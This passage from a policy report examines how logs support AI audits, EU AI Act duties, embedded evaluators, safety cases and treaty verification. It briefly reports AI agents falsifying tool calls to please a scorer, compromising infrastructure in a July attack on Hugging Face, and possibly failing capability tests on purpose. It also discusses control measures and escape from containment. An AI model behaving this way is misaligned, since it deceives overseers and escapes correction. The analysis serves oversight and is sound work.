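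Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI may help to write better specifications by criticising drafts or finding cases where two versions conflict. Dickson accepts that AI will probably speed up the search for proofs, but he doubts that it will solve the modelling problems soon, because experts have already spent millions of hours on them. He thinks AI able to make a decisive difference would arrive too late to protect anyone from the dangers that come with it.

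In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro says he aims to protect infrastructure from AI attacks with software that has no security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. Another participant replies that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agrees that this problem is "potentially huge". In the end state he has in mind, every AI must operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before then to be the most dangerous.

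## Logs as evidence in law, audits and safety cases

Nobody can yet prove that a whole AI agent will behave well, so regulators, auditors and buyers have to rely on weaker evidence, much of it from logs. The law mostly requires firms to keep logs but doesn't specify what the logs must prove, and AI developers still largely choose who checks the logs.

### The EU's AI Act

Three articles of the AI Act deal with the logs of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing.

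- Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after sale and oversee its operation.
- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

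Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the six-month period. Under an amendment made in July 2026, the high-risk rules apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, from 2 December 2027. Zhao gives 2 August 2028 as the date for products covered by Annex I, which already have their own EU safety rules.

Article 12 specifies what a log must contain for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk use, the provider decides which events are relevant. None of the three articles mentions a hash chain, an outside checkpoint or an independent record, so an ordinary text file that the firm can edit might be enough.

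Articles 19 and 26 also cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls. Suppose a bank's agent runs on a developer's servers and uses a tool from a third company. That company may hold the best record of what the tool did, yet be neither the provider nor the deployer. Six months is also short for some disputes. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, well within six months, but a job applicant who learns of unfair treatment a year later may find that the logs no longer exist.

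These duties don't apply to many agents. A firm's email assistant probably isn't a high-risk system. The duties probably wouldn't have covered the runs that led to the attack on Hugging Face either, because those were internal evaluations and the Act exempts most research and testing before a system goes on the market.

### Standards in draft

Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international project on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. A provider that follows a European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers if the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. In September 2026, Zhao said standards bodies were still drafting their guidance on logging. The drafts Zhao could read covered what a system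 should record, but not which records would settle a particular claim.

AIMS, an IETF draft on the identity and authorization of agents, is stricter than the AI Act on one point, since it requires audit records to be tamper-evident. The requirement has no legal force and applies only to software that claims to follow the draft, which may still change. AIMS also specifies that a confirmation in an agent's own interface isn't an authorization by itself, the distinction that decided the case of the email to the press address. But it leaves each firm to write its own policy and compliance test.

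Operators often claim that their logs are "complete and tamper-proof". Zhao notes that an auditor can't confirm that a log is tamper-proof, even with an outside checkpoint and an independent record.

NIST's draft on documentation, AI 300-1, has a similar gap because it covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. A firm could follow it closely and still not document the approval step that its agent's safety depends on. Zhao proposes that each run record the version of the model, its tools, and controls such as the approval step, to establish that the deployed agent is the one the firm documented.

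### Who chooses the auditor

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and evaluators have no uniform rules to invoke when a company refuses a request.

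Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

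Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk-assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Withholding customer data protects customers, but it probably also keeps METR from seeing many of the logs that show how Claude behaves in real use.

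Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still redact their reports. METR is in the third tier, with the access described above and publication rights similar to those in the second. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

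The companies agreed to these terms only after a dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September that evaluators could publish their main findings without editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether major redactions had been made.

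In all these arrangements, the company being examined chooses the examiner. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially. Its first embedded evaluator was Accenture, which has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with it.

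METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It can therefore publish an unwelcome finding without losing a fee, but it could lose that access and then have much less to publish.

Evaluators also rely on employees to tell them which records exist. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes one of the two as saying that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI said at the time that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks.

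A public register would let outsiders see who the auditors are, though it wouldn't change who hires them. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct.

### What remains after redaction

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, based on about 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and staff. This work began before the embedded-evaluator programme and is separate from it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

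Few of the reasons for that estimate are public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't repeat the reasoning. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

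The other report shows why outside access is still worth having. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports METR's judgement that the public report understated the acceleration overall, which nobody could have learned from the public version alone.

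Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. This is a serious argument, though it also suits a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

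Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the July attack, had set out the opposite priority weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she accepts that outsiders have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she doesn't want them to have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions as well. If reports include the evidence, other companies can copy methods that work, independent scientists can disagree, and readers can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. The July investigation did fairly well by this standard, and the November assessment did much worse.

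Anthropic could publish a salted cryptographic hash of each redacted passage. A court or regulator that later obtained the full text could then confirm that nobody had rewritten it. Until then, the public could not use the hash to check whether METR was right.

### How a safety case is built

An auditor checks whether records support a claim. A developer writing a safety case has a harder job, because the case has to justify a decision, such as releasing a model. The developer states which outcomes would be unacceptable, describes the setting, and breaks the claim "this system is safe enough here" into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence or on an assumption that a reviewer can challenge. The conclusion fails if any necessary part of the argument fails.

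An agent's behavior can depend heavily on its setting. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran in the setup used for the public version of ChatGPT. That result could support a safety case for ChatGPT but not one for the company's internal tests, even with the same model.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments a developer can make into four types. An inability argument claims that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. A control argument accepts that it might be able to, and claims that outside measures would stop it. A trustworthiness argument claims that the system would behave well even without such measures. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned people's trust. A verifiable log can support some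 premises of each type:

| Argument | Premises a log can support | Premises it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The named model took the tests with the stated tools and number of attempts, and the developer reported every run | The model tried its best, and nobody could get more out of it with better tools or instructions |
| Control | The gate checked every recorded action, monitors raised alarms, and staff responded within the stated time | The system has no route around the controls, and the people who attacked them in tests were as resourceful as the system |
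| Trustworthiness | The system behaved well in the recorded situations | It had good reasons for doing so and will do the same in situations the log doesn't contain |
| Deference | A particular adviser saw particular evidence, and its earlier answers proved right where people could check them | The adviser is right about questions that people can't check |

Logs help most with control arguments, because many of their premises concern what ordinary software and staff did. If the developer claims that someone reviews every high-priority alarm within ten minutes, timestamps from two separate systems can refute that claim or support it for a past month. No comparable record exists for checking a claim that the system has good reasons for what it does.

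An inability argument, which claims that a model can't do something dangerous, relies on logs of the model failing tests. A developer that ran a dangerous-capability test 50 times and reported only the 20 runs in which the model failed could present 20 intact, correctly signed transcripts. An outside checkpoint of all the runs, or a count of runs from whoever hosts the test, would reveal that 30 were missing, but neither would show whether the model had failed on purpose.

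Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely more on arguments from trustworthiness and deference as systems become more powerful. An inability argument stops working once a system can do the dangerous thing, and control becomes harder when the system is better than its overseers at finding gaps. Logs will then cover less of the safety case, even if they keep improving.

Developers may also need a safety case before they train a model. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to assess behaviour and test its safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company's aim to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". In September OpenAI published a follow-up post called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

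A safety case for training can't use logs of the finished model, because that model doesn't exist yet. The developer has to argue from smaller or earlier models and from records of the environment where training will take place. The environment records are stronger evidence. If network logs from a rehearsal show agents reaching the internet, the containment has failed, whatever the next model is like. The developer still has to argue that a more capable model wouldn't find a way out, even if the logs show no escape.

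### Two claims about a payment agent

Suppose a firm's AI agent prepares payments to suppliers, and a person must approve each one. Over a quarter, the agent proposes 220 payments and people refuse eight. The firm wants to show that the agent moved no money without approval that quarter. It also wants to stop requiring approval, so it must show that the agent is safe to give payment authority.

Four premises are enough for the first claim:

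1. The agent could make payments from only two accounts, as the bank's list of credentials confirms.
2. The bank's statements include every payment from those accounts, and they show 212.
3. The agent can't write to the server that stores approvals.
4. Each payment matches a different approval that names the same payee, account number and amount, and the approval came first.

A short program can check the fourth premise, and the bank vouches for the first two. The agent's own log can help explain a payment, but the auditor could support the claim without it. As with the March emails, a single payment missing from complete approval records would refute the claim.

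The claim also covers less than it may seem to. If the agent changed a supplier's account number in the firm's records and a person then approved a payment to the new account, the money would go to the wrong place even though all four premises held. An auditor concerned about this should ask for a second claim that covers changes to supplier details.

The second claim, about payment authority, concerns a setting that doesn't exist yet. A person reviewed every payment in the record, and the firm now proposes to remove that review. The eight refusals don't count against the first claim, because no money moved, but they count heavily against the second. If the reviewers were right to refuse, the agent would have made eight bad payments on its own, or 3.6% of those it proposed.

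Even if the approvers refused nothing, the rate of bad proposals could be as high as 1.4% by the rule of three, and this limit assumes they would have caught any bad one. The AI Act's Article 14 requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An approval server can't record whether the approver read the invoice. Removing the approval step could also attract fraudsters, who gain more by deceiving an agent that can pay on its own. The old record contains few such attempts, so it can't show how the agent would handle them.

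The firm could make the second claim easier to support by changing the setting. Suppose the bank refuses any payment over \$500 and stops the agent at \$5,000 a day. Every week a member of staff compares the bank statement with invoices and delivery notes, and can cancel the agent's credentials at once. If the agent began making bad payments just after one check, the most it could lose before the next would be

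$$7 \times \$5{,}000 = \$35{,}000$$

This is a control argument, so it holds whatever the agent intends, provided that the bank enforces the limit, the agent has no other way to pay and the weekly check detects bad payments. The third premise is the weakest, because an invented supplier with convincing paperwork could pass every check. The loss would then grow by up to \$35,000 a week.

The daily limit matters because approving actions one at a time doesn't control their total. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and lists bounds on aggregation, which limit what individually permitted actions can add up to, among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents. Nobody can add up small disclosures of confidential information as simply as a bank adds up dollars.

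### Agreements between states

A government that signs an agreement about AI has the same difficulty as the firm's auditor, but it faces a party that may control its own courts, networks and intelligence services. In July 2025 Harack and colleagues estimated which kinds of agreement states could verify at the time, and which they could verify after five years of serious work:

| Agreement | Verifiable when they wrote | After five years' work |
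|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pooling resources for a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

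The political limits concern misuse. A state that shares chips has to accept the risk that the recipient will use them against it. Joint projects are easier because the institution running them normally gives members enough information to see where their contributions go.

Satellites and spies can reveal that a state is building data centres and power stations, but not reliably what the computers inside are doing. So a state that wants to convince others it is following a rule about computation has to cooperate. Harack and colleagues would focus on chips because they are physical objects and so easier to control than data or algorithms. They made their estimates under pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small sites and that treaties may have to cover even military and intelligence uses.

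The main drawback is that the records that would prove compliance might also reveal military plans, personal data or trade secrets. A state may think it safer for a rival to be transparent than to be transparent itself. The jointly checked data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could reduce this risk, for example by re-running a sample of the logged computations and releasing only whether they complied. But each state would still have to let the other examine hardware and software closely enough to trust the result.

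Negative claims are particularly hard to verify. A state can show that it trained a permitted model by producing the record, but to show that it trained no forbidden one, it would have to account for every relevant chip. Weapons also move, so an inspector can't monitor them by watching one place. Harack and colleagues point out that better verification has allowed states to agree on more in the past. Near the end of the Cold War, new ways of checking missiles helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

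### Responsibility, deterrence and false assurance

A good log benefits users and victims mainly by helping to assign responsibility. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action of an agent to a person, see the limits of what that person delegated, and contest the result afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. For example, a user may give a task to an agent that an operator configured, the agent may pass part of it to a second agent, and that agent may call another company's tool. If an email then goes to the wrong address, each party can blame the others unless there are records from each stage. Those records can show whether the user asked for the email to go there, the operator allowed too much, or a malicious document misled one of the agents.

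Logs can also deter misconduct. A manager who has to approve a payment under their own name has a reason to read the invoice, and a firm gains little from editing its own log if a bank or mail gateway holds a separate one. It is less clear whether logs deter AI agents, since the agents that falsified tool calls in July did so because they expected a scorer to read those calls.

The case that logs help people correct problems faster is stronger, because separate records helped OpenAI and Hugging Face trace the July attack. But OpenAI's records of the Medicare breach went unread for weeks, so requiring firms to keep logs for six months may achieve little unless they must also review them.

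Critics worry that this checking will make people more confident than the evidence justifies. Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of verification, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. An auditor who signs off on a vague claim could make it more persuasive without adding any evidence for it. Cotra thinks evaluators should first produce much more evidence, as scientists do when they test hypotheses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make evaluation results informative beyond the specific settings tested.

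False assurance does harm when it changes a decision. A firm that adds a tamper-evident log and keeps its approval step loses only the cost of the log. If it drops the approval step because the log has passed an audit, it gives up a control that could stop a bad payment for a record that can only show that one was made. The buyer of an agent may make the same mistake on a larger scale by accepting "independently audited" in place of limits on what the agent can do.

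Auditors might prevent this by stating exactly what they checked. Zhao's worksheet has a line for what cannot be established. For the March emails, that line lists what Alvarez understood or intended and who is legally responsible. A regulator could require such a line on the front of every audit certificate. For the payment agent, it might read: "The auditor did not assess how the agent would behave without human approval."
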